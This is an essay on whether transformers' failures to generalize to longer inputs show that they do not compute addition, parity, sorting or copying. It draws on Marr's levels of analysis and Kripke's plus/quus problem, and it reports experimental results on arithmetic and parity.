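# Length-generalization failures as evidence about whether transformers compute arithmetic and algorithmic functions

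## The length test and the argument built on it

Length generalization is the ability of a trained model to give correct outputs on inputs longer than any in its training data. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, often lack it on arithmetic and other tasks with a simple, exact rule. A transformer trained on sums of up to a certain number of digits can make almost no errors at those lengths but get most somewhat longer sums wrong. Some researchers conclude that such a network never computed addition at all, while others reject that conclusion.

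### How a transformer produces an answer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a system for translating between languages. Its input is a sequence of tokens, the pieces a program cuts text into before the network receives it. Language models mostly use fragments of words as tokens (Phuong and Hutter, *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, 2022), while small arithmetic experiments usually use single digits or signs. The network stores a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token in a finite vocabulary. It first looks up the vector for each input token, and everything after that is arithmetic on vectors.

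Plain attention, the central operation in a transformer, gives the same result for 29 as for 92 unless something marks which digit came first. Most transformers therefore have a positional encoding, which signals where each token stands, either absolutely or relative to the other tokens. In the simplest version, the network adds a position vector $p_j$ to the j-th token's own vector $x_j$, so the token enters the first layer as $z_j = x_j + p_j$, in the notation of *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). Some networks learn the position vectors during training. Phuong and Hutter point out that this limits the input length, since the table of learned vectors must have a fixed size. Other networks compute the vectors from a formula, which in theory works at any length. Vaswani and colleagues used sines and cosines of different frequencies, partly because they hoped these might let the model handle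 sequences longer than those in training.

Attention lets each position collect information from other positions. For the position at hand the network computes a query vector $q$. For every position $t$ that it may draw on, it computes a key vector $k_t$ and a value vector $v_t$. The product of query and key is a score for how relevant token $t$ is, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

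$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the query and key vectors. The output is the weighted average of the values, $\sum_t \alpha_t v_t$. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The weights are positive and sum to 1 for any number of tokens.

A layer consists of attention, usually several copies side by side, followed by a small network that processes each position separately. Vaswani and colleagues stacked six layers to process the source sentence and six more to produce the translation. The designer chooses the number of layers before training, and a standard transformer uses the same number to add three-digit numbers as to add 300-digit numbers. A person adding on paper, by contrast, takes more steps when the numbers are longer.

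The network runs more times when the answer is longer, because it produces the answer one token at a time. After the last layer, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A program picks one token, usually the most probable in arithmetic experiments, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. This repeats until the program picks a special end token. In GPT models, a mask prevents each position from using information from later positions.

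This loop makes scratchpads useful. A scratchpad, also called chain of thought, consists of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye and colleagues tried the idea first on long addition. A typical scratchpad, from *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022), works through 128 + 367 in four lines. The first line holds the whole problem and a carry of 0. The second holds the remaining problem, 12 + 36, the digit 5 and a carry of 1. The third holds 1 + 3, the digits 95 and a carry of 0, and the fourth holds the answer, 495. Each line requires at most one column of work, and since each line becomes part of the input for the next, the model can read the carry from the previous line instead of working it out again.

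### Addition, parity, sorting and copying

Addition takes two numerals and returns the numeral of their sum. The school method works through the columns from right to left. In each column, one adds the two digits and any carry, writes down the last digit of the result, and carries a 1 if the result is more than 9. Carries are the difficult part. There are none in 9980 + 19 = 9999, but in 9980 + 29 = 10009 a carry starts in the tens column and continues to the front. Changing the 1 in 19 to a 2 therefore changes every digit of the answer except the last.

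Parity takes a string of 0s and 1s and returns whether the number of 1s is even or odd. The string 00110 contains two 1s, so its parity is even. Changing any one symbol reverses the answer, so a method that skips part of the string cannot be reliable. In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2024) wrote a scratchpad for parity that records the parity so far as a plus for even or a minus for odd, and switches the sign at each 1. For 00110, the signs are plus, minus, plus.

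In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a list of different integers followed by a separator token, and must then output the same integers from smallest to largest. For example, if the list is 7 2 9 4, the correct output is 2 4 7 9.

Copying returns the input unchanged, so a c d b becomes a c d b. Zhou and colleagues distinguish between copying strings with repeated symbols and copying strings without them. When no symbol repeats, the model can find the next symbol by looking up which one followed the current symbol in the input, which takes no counting. This rule fails on a string such as a a b a, where the symbol a is followed once by a and once by b, so the model has to keep track of its place.

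Addition, parity (whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even or odd number of 1s), sorting and copying are all defined for inputs of any finite length. A short rule also extends the answer from each length to the next. Addition works out one more column at the front, parity flips if the new symbol is a 1, sorting inserts one more item, and copying adds one more symbol. A few lines of text can therefore specify the correct output for infinitely many inputs, and an experimenter can check a model at any length without gathering data. A particular experiment may still limit the length. Gatmiry and colleagues draw their integers without repetition from a fixed range, so their lists cannot have more items than the range has integers.

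### The test

Laboratories run the length test in nearly the same way. Researchers train a transformer on inputs up to some length N (the training range), confirm that it is near perfect at those lengths, and then measure its accuracy on longer inputs. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, did this with binary addition (for example, 1011 + 0110 = 10001). They trained on numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested at 20, 25 and so on up to 60. Two standard transformers, one with 3 layers and one with 60, fitted the training range but degraded sharply past it. Average accuracy on the longer sums varied little when they retrained the network, with a standard deviation across runs of less than one percentage point.

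The usual score is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every symbol is right. Kuo and colleagues also require the end token to be in the right place. Exact match suits arithmetic, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, but it is severe on long outputs. If a model gets each output symbol right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it scores about 81% on answers of 21 symbols and about 54% on answers of 61, even though its accuracy per symbol hasn't changed. A small constant error rate can therefore explain a gradual decline in exact match, but not a fall to zero just past N. Parity avoids this problem when the whole answer is one symbol, though blind guessing then scores one half.

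The content of the training data matters as much as its maximum length. Zhou and colleagues draw training lengths evenly from 1 to the maximum and shift the problems within the network's input window so that training reaches all the learned position vectors. Otherwise, longer test inputs would use vectors that training had never adjusted. Two numbers drawn at random rarely produce a long chain of carries, so they test separately on sums built to have the longest chain possible, such as 381 + 619 = 1000. Gatmiry and colleagues train on lists of exactly 16 integers and test at every length from 2 upwards, so shorter lists are unfamiliar too. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), most models train on strings up to length 50 and some on strings up to 256, and the test lengths scale with each model's maximum training length.

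The length test requires near-perfect accuracy inside the training range. In *Show Your Work*, Nye and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters on sums of 1 to 8 digits and tested them on 9 and 10. Without a scratchpad, the models failed completely on the longer sums. But even the largest model had not mastered the shorter ones, so the result shows a failure to learn the task and is weak evidence about length generalization. The fixed-depth networks of Kuo and colleagues provide clearer evidence because they did fit the training range.

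Transformers can also pass the test. Zhou and colleagues trained one to count from one given number to another on sequences up to length 50, and it was near perfect on sequences of length 100. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, transformers stay near perfect on longer strings for two tasks that depend on counting symbols, but not for parity. The architecture therefore does not force failure on longer inputs for every task, and failures need an explanation where they occur. A pass covers only the lengths tested. Zhou and colleagues stopped at 150 in the counting task, and they do not expect a trained transformer to match the correct algorithm on all inputs, given finite numerical precision and finite training.

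### What kind of claim "it computes addition" is

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing machine, using a supermarket cash register as his example. His distinction helps to place the claim.

The computational level concerns what a machine does and why. Of a cash register, Marr wrote, "What it does is arithmetic". He treated addition as a mapping from pairs of numbers to single numbers, so 3 and 4 map to 7 however the numbers are written or the sum is carried out. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether they are divided into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Marr called it a theorem that these four conditions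 define addition, but arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 9999, like the mileage counter in an old car, also satisfies all four. The conditions therefore do not determine what a register should do with a total that has more digits than it can hold.

The algorithmic level concerns how the machine adds, which involves a representation for the numbers and a procedure that works on it. Cash registers usually use decimal digits and the school method of carrying. A machine could instead represent thirty-seven in binary, as 100101, and reach the same sums by a different procedure. The third level, implementation, is the physical device. Marr observed that a cash register built from transistors may follow the same algorithm as a child with a pencil, although the two have nothing physical in common. He held that the three levels constrain one another only loosely, so someone who knows that a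 device adds still knows very little about its procedure or its parts.

Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, recommended the scheme to their own field, arguing that critics and defenders of a system often argue at different levels without noticing. Their example is the complaint that a game-playing network does not really know what a ball is. This may mean that the training goal did not require knowledge of objects, or that the network is the wrong kind of system to represent them, and the two complaints need different answers.

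"This transformer computes addition" is a function ascription, a computational-level claim that a system computes a named function, without specifying how. An engineer built the register to add, but nobody can simply look up the function that a trained network computes. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) starts its computational-level analysis from the training objective, which for a language model is to predict the next token. For a transformer trained on sums up to length N, the objective covers only the next token in those sums. Ascribing addition to the network goes beyond the objective and makes a claim about the mapping that the trained weights produce.

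Marr used failures chiefly as evidence about algorithms. He wrote that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. Such evidence from human perception persuaded him and Tomaso Poggio that the brain did not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, so they replaced the algorithm but kept the computational theory. He compared the distinction between the computational level and the other levels to the linguist's distinction between competence and performance. The argument from length failures uses failures as evidence about the computational level, one level above the algorithm.

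### The argument

For addition it runs as follows, and the other three functions can take its place.

1. Addition assigns a correct output to every pair of numbers, whatever their length.
2. The trained model gives correct outputs up to length N and wrong outputs beyond it.
3. A system computes a function only if it gives the output that the function assigns wherever the function assigns one.
4. So the model does not compute addition.

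The first premise follows from the definition of addition. The second is empirical, and whether it holds varies from model to model. It also assumes that the model produces outputs beyond N that can be scored. Zhou and colleagues explain that it normally does because, positional encodings aside, a fixed set of weights defines a function on sequences of every length. A network that fails on 30-digit sums therefore still returns answers, but they are wrong. The third premise is a definition of "computes", and the word can be defined in other ways.

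If the argument is sound, then even on short sums, where all its answers were right, the model was computing some function other than addition that gives the same answers as addition up to length N.

Published work more often concludes that a model has not learned the correct algorithm than that it does not compute the function. Zhou and colleagues describe length generalization as a "proxy" for whether a model has learned the correct strategy for a task. They also report the view of Dziri and colleagues (2023) that transformers will not generalize robustly because they solve such tasks by matching patterns instead of learning the true algorithm. Strategies and algorithms belong to Marr's second level. Saying that a model has not learned the school method of addition is a weaker claim than saying that it does not compute addition, because the school method is only one way to add.

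The reply is that the model does compute the function, but with limited resources, just as a pocket calculator computes addition but cannot show a sum too long for its display. On this account, the errors beyond N come from a resource limit. A resource limit is a bound on something the procedure uses (positions, numerical precision, layers or output tokens) that one could raise without changing the procedure.

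## What it can mean for a finite machine to compute addition

The length argument and the calculator reply use the word "computes" in different senses. In this debate, "machine M computes function f" has at least four readings:

1. Total reading: M gives f's value on every input for which f has one.
2. Finite-range reading: M gives f's value on every input in a stated finite set.
3. Procedural reading: M carries out a length-uniform procedure for f until some resource runs out. A length-uniform procedure is a single procedure that gives the right output at every length as long as it has the resources to run.
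4. Normal-conditions reading: M would give f's value under conditions that someone has specified.

A wrong answer beyond the training limit N bears on each of these differently.

### An eight-digit calculator

A calculator whose display and memory hold eight digits shows 99,999,999 for 99,999,998 + 1 and an error sign for 99,999,999 + 1. Of the $10^{16}$ ordered pairs of numbers a user can enter, almost half have a sum too long to display.

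On the total reading, this calculator does not compute addition, and neither does any other physical device. A failure beyond N refutes the claim that a machine computes addition, but so would a first failure at ten million digits. The third premise of the length argument is the total reading. Defenders of the argument can consistently say that calculators don't strictly add either. The argument is then sound, but it puts the trained network in the same class as every calculator, which is presumably not what they wanted to show.

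Finite memory alone does not prevent a machine from computing addition. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, describes a 1984 lecture in which the philosopher Saul Kripke explained how a finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed number of internal states, can add and why it cannot multiply. To add, it can read the digits column by column from the right, and it needs only two states, "carry" and "no carry". For 68 + 57, it reads 8 and 7, writes 5 and enters the carry state. It then reads 6 and 5, writes 2 and stays in the carry state. Finally, it writes 1, which gives 125. The same two states are enough for numbers of any length.

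Unlike addition, multiplication of arbitrarily long numbers requires more than a fixed number of states. The product of $10^n$ with itself is a 1 followed by 2n zeros. After the last input column, the automaton still has to write n − 1 zeros and then a 1 with no further input, so it has to keep track of n. If it has k states and n is greater than k, it must repeat a state during these steps, so it keeps writing zeros and never writes the 1.

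The abstract two-state adder computes addition on the total reading, but a physical copy does not, because its parts wear out. The pocket calculator fails much earlier, at nine digits, because its store is too small.

On the finite-range reading, the calculator computes addition for all pairs whose sum is at most 99,999,999, and what it does with longer sums is irrelevant. This claim can be checked by brute force. *Quus, Redux*, a blog post about a calculator with a three-digit screen, describes a second machine that enters all one million possible pairs and compares the outputs with a candidate function. The same check for eight digits would take about four months at a billion pairs a second. It would give every output on a finite list of inputs, but addition is not the only function that matches those outputs.

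The procedural reading is closest to what people seem to mean when they say that calculators add. *Computational Implementation* (2016) describes a program as a set of instructions to which a computation must conform, and quotes the logician Solomon Feferman, for whom a Turing machine follows a finite table of instructions without limits on time or space. The instructions for column addition don't specify a length, so a calculator that works through the columns until its memory is full has followed them as far as it could. On this reading, a wrong answer at five digits, with memory to spare, would be evidence that the calculator doesn't add, but an overflow at nine digits would not. Applying the procedural reading to a failure therefore requires knowing what the procedure is and where its resources end, both of which a calculator's circuit diagram shows.

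People judge each other by this standard too. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, observes that a child passes a multiplication exam by multiplying fairly short numbers, and that a few slips do not count against her if her written work shows the right algorithm. The post cautions that a language model's written steps are further output and may not reflect how the network reached its answer.

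What it takes to "carry out" a procedure is disputed. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* attributes a simple condition to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which is that the physical states of a system can be mapped to the formal states of an automaton so that the physical changes over some period match the automaton's steps. This condition is too easy to satisfy. Putnam himself argued, in Burgess's summary, that it would let one attribute any computational description to any physical system. A usable version must fix the mapping beforehand and require that the system would also take the right steps for inputs that nobody entered.

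The normal-conditions reading depends on which conditions are listed. If the list contains only a charged battery, an undamaged circuit and a moderate temperature, the calculator does not compute addition, because it shows an error sign at nine digits even when those conditions hold. If the list also requires that the sum fit on the display, the claim is the same as the finite-range claim. If the condition is "given as much display and memory as the sum needs", the claim is about a larger machine that nobody has built. For a calculator, this comes close to the procedural reading, because engineers know how they would extend the circuit. A failure beyond N counts against the claim only if the listed conditions held when it occurred.

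When a problem is too long for it, a calculator shows an error sign, while a transformer returns a number that looks like any other. Some eight-digit devices drop the leading digit instead of showing an error, so that 60,000,000 + 50,000,000 comes out as 10,000,000. Every output of such a device agrees with addition modulo $10^8$, which is how an eight-digit mileage counter adds. We could say that the device adds but has too little storage, or that it computes a different function without error, and the outputs fit both descriptions.

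### Plus and quus

Kripke made a problem of this kind famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). His question was about people and what they mean by "plus". In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant another function, quus:

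$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If so, the answer consistent with past usage is 5. Kripke called the suggestion wild and had no doubt that it is false. But if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false, and the person's past answers can't, because they all fit both functions. The sceptic grants that the person's memory and arithmetic are faultless, so miscalculation is not the issue.

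Pointing to a further rule does not help. Suppose the person learned to add by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic can then say that by "count" the person meant "quount", which agrees with counting on every heap counted so far.

For a transformer trained on numbers of up to five digits, the threshold becomes 100,000. Every function that agrees with addition on numbers below 100,000 fits the training data, and correct answers in the training range, exactly as well as addition does. Allowing one more digit adds 990 billion pairs in which at least one number has six digits. If the answer to each can be any number of up to seven digits, then $10^{6{,}930{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ functions agree with addition up to five digits, and only one of them also agrees with it at six digits.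 Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models along these lines in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*.

The network's case differs from Kripke's because the sceptic relies on the person not yet having faced the larger numbers, whereas an experimenter can give the network six-digit numbers and observe its outputs. If the network fails this length test, the function g defined by its actual outputs is not addition, and showing this requires no sceptical argument.

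But this does not settle which function the machine computes, because Kripke also raised a problem about systematic mistakes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Smith answers 28 to 19 + 19 because he never carries. He could be adding and making mistakes, or correctly computing a function like addition without the carrying. If his answers are the only evidence, they fit both descriptions. The same problem arises for a network that is right up to five digits and wrong at six. It computes g perfectly according to the length argument, whereas the calculator reply is that it computes addition and makes errors on long sums. Testing at more lengths gives more values of g, but does not determine which of them are errors.

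Kripke had a third complaint, which he thought lay behind almost all the others. What someone means by "plus" should determine how they *ought* to answer, and facts about how they do answer cannot determine that. This complaint has much less force against the claim that a network computes addition, since that claim need not imply that the network is under any obligation. The complaint applies again only when we call an output an "error", which implies a standard that the output failed to meet.

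### Dispositions and ideal conditions

Kripke rejected the obvious answer to the sceptic, that meaning plus consists in being disposed to answer with the sum, because dispositions are finite too. A person who means plus but has not yet seen 68 + 57 would answer 125, while someone who means quus would answer 5. But some numbers are so long that a person would die before taking them in. The Internet Encyclopedia uses the name "skaddition" for a function that agrees with addition on all pairs small enough for the person to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 for the rest, so everything the person would ever say fits both functions.

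Simon Blackburn objected that ordinary dispositions also cover infinitely many cases. A fragile glass would break if struck in any of infinitely many places, including Alpha Centauri, though nobody can get it there intact. Likewise, the answer a person would accept for enormous numbers is the one they would get by repeating the steps they already use. Paul Boghossian disputed the comparison, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The glass would have the same physical make-up on Alpha Centauri, but a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add sufficiently large numbers. Such a brain might also let them beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, so what they would do with it is not evidence of the dispositions they have.

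Boghossian's objection seems weaker against a calculator than against a person. A manufacturer can sell a twelve-digit model with the same adding circuit and more memory. Whether the circuit still produces correct sums is a matter of fact, even if calling the new model "the same machine" is a matter of choice.

C. B. Martin and John Heil tried a different defence, arguing that a disposition can be present but not show itself because something interferes, as when a sprinkler puts out a fire that would otherwise have burned down the house. On their view, someone who fails at a long sum still has the disposition to add, but fatigue or poor memory interferes with it. Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, reply that this works for outside interference and for passing states such as drunkenness, but not for a thing's own permanent features. They compare Joon, who cannot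 digest lactose but avoids discomfort by mixing the missing enzyme into his milk, with Jim, whose body makes the enzyme. Although the same enzyme digests the lactose in both cases, Joon is still lactose intolerant, with an antidote, and Jim is not. A person's inability to hold twenty-digit numbers in mind is permanent and internal, so by the same reasoning that person has no disposition to add them. The same reasoning applies to a calculator that can store only eight digits, because that limit is also permanent and internal.

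Handfield and Bird consider the calculator, with ten digits instead of eight. One might divide it into a display, a memory and a processor, and say that the processor carries out the addition rule while the display and memory merely limit it. They find this promising but incomplete. Without the memory, the processor only adds two single digits and a carry, which is not yet addition of long numbers. The proposal also leaves unexplained why the processor alone should determine what the whole machine is disposed to do, when the processor together with its small memory has a different disposition. They call this the privileging problem. They don't claim it is unsolvable, but say that, to their knowledge, no defender of dispositions had begun to work on a solution.

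The definition of a resource limit has the same problem. To call the store a resource that could be enlarged "without changing the procedure", one must already have decided which part of the machine is the procedure. For calculators, at least, there is a principled way to decide, which is to install a twelve-digit store and change nothing else. If the machine now adds twelve-digit numbers, the old limit was in the store. If it still drops everything after the eighth digit, the limit was in the instructions. The philosophical worry about which disposition belongs to "the whole" remains, but anyone can observe which outcome occurs.

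A clause such as "under ideal conditions" or "other things being equal" is a more general version of the same defence. Kripke objects that the clause can be spelled out in only two ways. The first is physical, something like "if my brain had enough extra matter and I lived long enough", but nobody knows what would happen then. Kripke wrote that such experiments "might lead me to go insane", or to behave according to a quus-like rule. The second refers to intentions, "if I had the means to carry out what I intend by 'plus'", which assumes the fact that the sceptic is asking for.

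Jared Warren proposes a clause that avoids both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of his 2020 paper, a person means addition if they are stably disposed to answer with the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. "Normal" only means that nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, interferes with their general thinking. Critics reply that a person in these situations could just as well mean a quus-like function and regularly get it wrong.

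Warren's clause has a more practical problem when applied to a network, because "the overwhelming majority" depends on how one weights the inputs. Suppose a network adds numbers of up to five digits correctly and gets longer ones wrong. If people mostly ask it short sums, it is almost always right. But among all pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, only one in ten billion has both numbers at five digits or fewer.

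David Lewis held that addition is a more natural function than quaddition, which is "worse by a disjunction". Nothing in the person marks a change at 57, so on his view they mean addition. One usual objection is that "natural" has a clear sense for physical properties but no obvious one for mathematical functions. Another is that people know what they mean without inferring it from simplicity. The second objection hardly matters for networks, since nobody supposes that a network knows its function by introspection, and researchers have to infer it anyway. The first does apply to networks. Training acts on the transformer, and the function that is simplest to write in mathematical notation may not be the simplest for a transformer to represent.

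### Machines that break down

Kripke argues in his book, and at greater length in the 1984 lecture, that a person cannot settle what "plus" means by building an adding machine and saying, "By 'plus' I mean whatever this does." One reason is that the machine, like the person, is finite. His more interesting reason is that machines break down. An abstract program never fails, but every physical machine that runs it will sometimes malfunction and eventually stop, so its actual outputs do not match the function everywhere. Burgess illustrates this with "nultiplication", which agrees with multiplication for inputs below some number N and gives zero otherwise. He takes N to be a power of ten larger than the number of particles in the visible universe. Computers already multiply larger numbers than that, but the example works with any N that exceeds every number a device will ever multiply, because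 no output will then distinguish the two functions.

In Burgess's reconstruction, the crucial point of the lecture is that malfunctioning is not a physical property. A machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, so it malfunctions only relative to a program. The same jammed gear can be a breakdown in a multiplying machine and normal operation in a machine that computes some other function. Saying that a machine would give the product if it did not malfunction therefore cannot settle which program it is running, because we need to know the program to identify the malfunctions.

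Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, defended computational accounts and functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do rather than what they are made of. He argued that the usual definition of physical computation needs only a "very minor and natural elaboration" to escape Kripke's criticisms, and that this does not make the definition circular. If the elaboration is a clause about normal operation, it faces the objection in *Two New Philosophical Problems for Robo-Ethics*, which restates Kripke's point for two functions F and G. When their values differ, a computer that is operating normally as a computer of F is breaking down as a computer of G, and vice versa, so a list of normal conditions would already favour one function.

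This objection seems to me too strong if it rules out every physical description of normal operation. Engineers specify a chip's supply voltage and temperature range without mentioning sums. But such conditions are too weak to make length failures count as malfunctions. A network that gives a wrong 30-digit sum is still running on undamaged hardware at the right voltage, and every multiplication inside it is correct.

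Kripke accepted that when people ask what program an ordinary machine is running, the designer's intentions settle which program it should run. People usually ask this about machines that someone designed, not about one that "just fell from the sky", in the phrase Burgess quotes. Kripke thought the question could not be answered this way for brains. Trained networks are an intermediate case. Engineers choose the task and the training data, so they know what the network is for, but nobody designed the procedure in its weights.

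In *Physical Computation* (2015), Gualtiero Piccinini defines a computing system as a mechanism that has the function, meaning the purpose, of manipulating its inputs according to a rule. It miscomputes when it gives a different output from the one it is supposed to give. This largely matches how people ordinarily judge the calculator cases. A damaged calculator that shows 6 for 2 + 2 miscomputes a sum, so we need not say that it correctly computes some strange function. An overflow at nine digits is not a miscomputation, because the machine is not supposed to handle nine digits.

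The dispute is over where purposes come from. Burgess separates function as activity from function as purpose. An artificial heart is for pumping blood because its inventor built it for that. If natural hearts are the product of evolution, then on his view they pump blood but are not *for* pumping it, so a definition that relies on purposes does not apply to them. This objection does not affect networks, because people build them for a purpose, but there is another problem. Suppose researchers want a network to add numbers of any length. Its wrong answers to long sums are then miscomputations, but so are nearly all the outputs of a network with random weights that the same researchers have not yet trained. Purpose determines which answers count as wrong. Whether anything in the weights performs addition is a separate question, which the procedural reading addresses.

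### Whether the finite-range reading is trivial

None of these disputes affects the finite-range reading. Plus and a quus function that first differs from it at 100,000 are the same function on numbers of up to five digits, so a network that adds all such numbers correctly computes both functions on that range. This claim can seem too weak to be interesting, since a printed table of sums computes addition on a finite range in the same sense.

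A small network may have too little room to store a table of every sum. There are 100,000 whole numbers from 0 to 99,999, which form $10^{10}$ ordered pairs. The largest sum is 199,998, so each entry takes about 17.6 bits and the full table takes about 22 gigabytes, or 11 if 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 share an entry. A network with a million 32-bit weights can hold only 4 megabytes. If it adds nearly all pairs correctly, it cannot be storing the answers one by one and must be using some regularity in addition.

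The argument works only for long enough numbers. The table of all two-digit sums takes 10 kilobytes and the table of all three-digit sums about 1.4 megabytes, so the same network could in principle store either one. The four-digit table takes about 180 megabytes and does not fit. Large language models have billions of weights and might be able to store even the 22-gigabyte table for five-digit sums. For them, a better argument is that a model cannot have stored the answer to a sum that was not in its training data. A million different training examples cover only one in ten thousand five-digit pairs, so a model that correctly adds pairs it was not trained on is working out the answers some other way.

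If a model makes no mistakes on 10,000 fresh random pairs, its error rate on random pairs is probably below 0.03%, but it could still get up to three million of the $10^{10}$ possible sums wrong. These errors may all be of one kind. For example, in 450,000 of the pairs, a carry starts in the last column and runs through all five. A random sample of 10,000 contains such a pair only about a third of the time, so a model could get all 450,000 wrong and still pass. This is why Zhou and colleagues tested separately on sums with the longest possible carry chains.

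With those precautions, the finite-range claim rules out a table of whole sums, but it does not show which regularity the network uses. Column addition uses a table of 200 entries, two for each pair of digits, with and without a carry. A network could apply one such table in every column, or it could hold a separate table for each of the five columns, with 1,000 entries in all. Both networks would be right on all $10^{10}$ pairs, and both would be far too small to store the sums, but only the network with one table has a procedure that extends to a sixth column.

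Everyone agrees that computer chips can add, and some do it with 64 copies of one small circuit, one for each digit of a 64-digit binary number. Using separate parts for separate columns therefore does not rule out computing addition. Because the circuits are identical, an engineer knows exactly what a 65th would be. A network's five tables may not be identical, since training could have shaped each one separately. If they differ, the weights do not determine what a sixth table would contain.

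## Where trained transformers fail: parity, addition, sorting and copying

### Addition and multiplication

In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add numbers with up to five digits and tested them on numbers with 6 to 20 digits. Every network was 100% correct at the training lengths. With absolute positional encodings, the best network got 3.1% of six-digit sums right, and none got any right at 10 digits or more. Relative encodings, which signal how far apart two tokens are, worked much better. The table gives exact match in percent, averaged over three seeds (random starting points for training). In a "shared" network, all layers have the same weights.

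| Network | Encoding | 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 6 layers | absolute | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard, 6 layers | relative | 100 | 99.9 | 97.2 | 21.3 |
| Standard, 10 layers | relative | 98.9 | 74.6 | 47.3 | 0.4 |
| Shared, 6 layers | relative | 92.1 | 70.6 | 31.2 | 0.1 |
| Shared, 10 layers | relative | 100 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 18.2 |

The larger network did better with shared layers and worse without them, so size alone does not predict the outcome.

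The researchers think networks with absolute encodings fail because each position has its own vector. The network has to learn the rules of addition again for every position, and training on five-digit numbers never reaches the later ones. To check whether carrying was the obstacle, they also trained networks on addition without carries, where 99 and 35 give 24. Networks with relative encodings succeeded on longer numbers. Those with absolute encodings still failed, but they almost always got the five leftmost digits right, and training had covered those positions. In ordinary addition, the absolute networks seemed to learn each output digit separately, while the relative networks learned the first and last digits early and all the others together. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the relative networks apply one rule in every column.

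One network with absolute encodings still got 73.3% of the longer, ten-digit problems right when it had to give only the last two digits of the sum. The length of that answer doesn't grow with the inputs, so having to produce longer answers seems to be a large part of the difficulty.

The networks did worse at multiplication. They multiplied numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three digits with at least 98.9% accuracy, but scored 0% when the first number had six digits, whichever encoding they used. A machine with a fixed number of states can multiply a number of any length by a number below 1,000, because the carry never exceeds 998. Such a machine cannot multiply two arbitrarily long numbers, but that limit does not explain this failure.

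Jelassi and colleagues trained a transformer to multiply longer numbers by including a few long examples in its training set, a method they call train set priming. When 50 of the 5,000 training examples had a 35-digit first factor, accuracy came close to 100% whether the first factor had five digits or 35. Retraining a finished network on long products took about 1,000 long examples, and the network then lost the ability to compute short products. Since 50 examples are too few to teach 35-digit multiplication from scratch, the primed network presumably reuses what it learned from short products.

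But the gain did not extend to other lengths. Networks primed at 35 digits failed at every other new length, and networks primed only at even lengths failed at odd ones. To succeed at every length from 6 to 35, networks needed 500 long examples spread across those lengths. A procedure that works at 32 and 34 digits but fails at 33 is not length-uniform, even if the network reuses some arithmetic at each length. Priming is also not strictly length generalization, because the training data includes long inputs.

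Later work extended the range for addition considerably. *Position Coupling* (2024) trained networks on sums of at most 10 to 40 digits, using a different way of numbering the positions, and the best six-layer networks were near perfect on 200-digit sums. The early collapse at 6 or 20 digits therefore came from the particular networks and encodings, not from a general limit on transformers.

### Parity

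Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned LaMDA, an older Google language model, on examples of parity. The paper gives the training lengths as 10 to 21 bits in the main text and 3 to 20 in an appendix, while the test strings had 3 to 40 bits. Models with 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion parameters all failed on the longer strings in much the same way.

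A second experiment used only 30-bit strings, with 10 to 20 ones in training and 1 to 30 in the test. Accuracy was 100% for the numbers of ones covered in training. For the others it averaged about 50%, swinging between 0% and nearly 100% from one number to the next. The swings arose because the model tended to give one fixed answer when a string had far more ones than zeros and another when it had far fewer, and a fixed answer is right for every second number of ones.

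The calculator reply does not easily explain this result. Training had covered all 30 positions, and no test string was longer than the training strings. The model also failed on strings with fewer ones than it had seen, although a device that runs out of some resource should still handle smaller cases. Anil and colleagues infer that the model had learned to count the ones and apply thresholds to the count, a method that does not help with unfamiliar counts.

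Fine-tuning the model to write out the running parity in a scratchpad did not solve the problem. On longer strings, it made mistakes even in the first few steps, which it got right on shorter strings. Each step depends on only two tokens, the last parity written and the next input bit. Models trained with all other tokens hidden generalized perfectly to longer strings. A transformer can therefore learn the step, and the difficulty lies in finding the two relevant tokens among many. Since these were newly trained models, the result does not show that the original ones had learned the right step.

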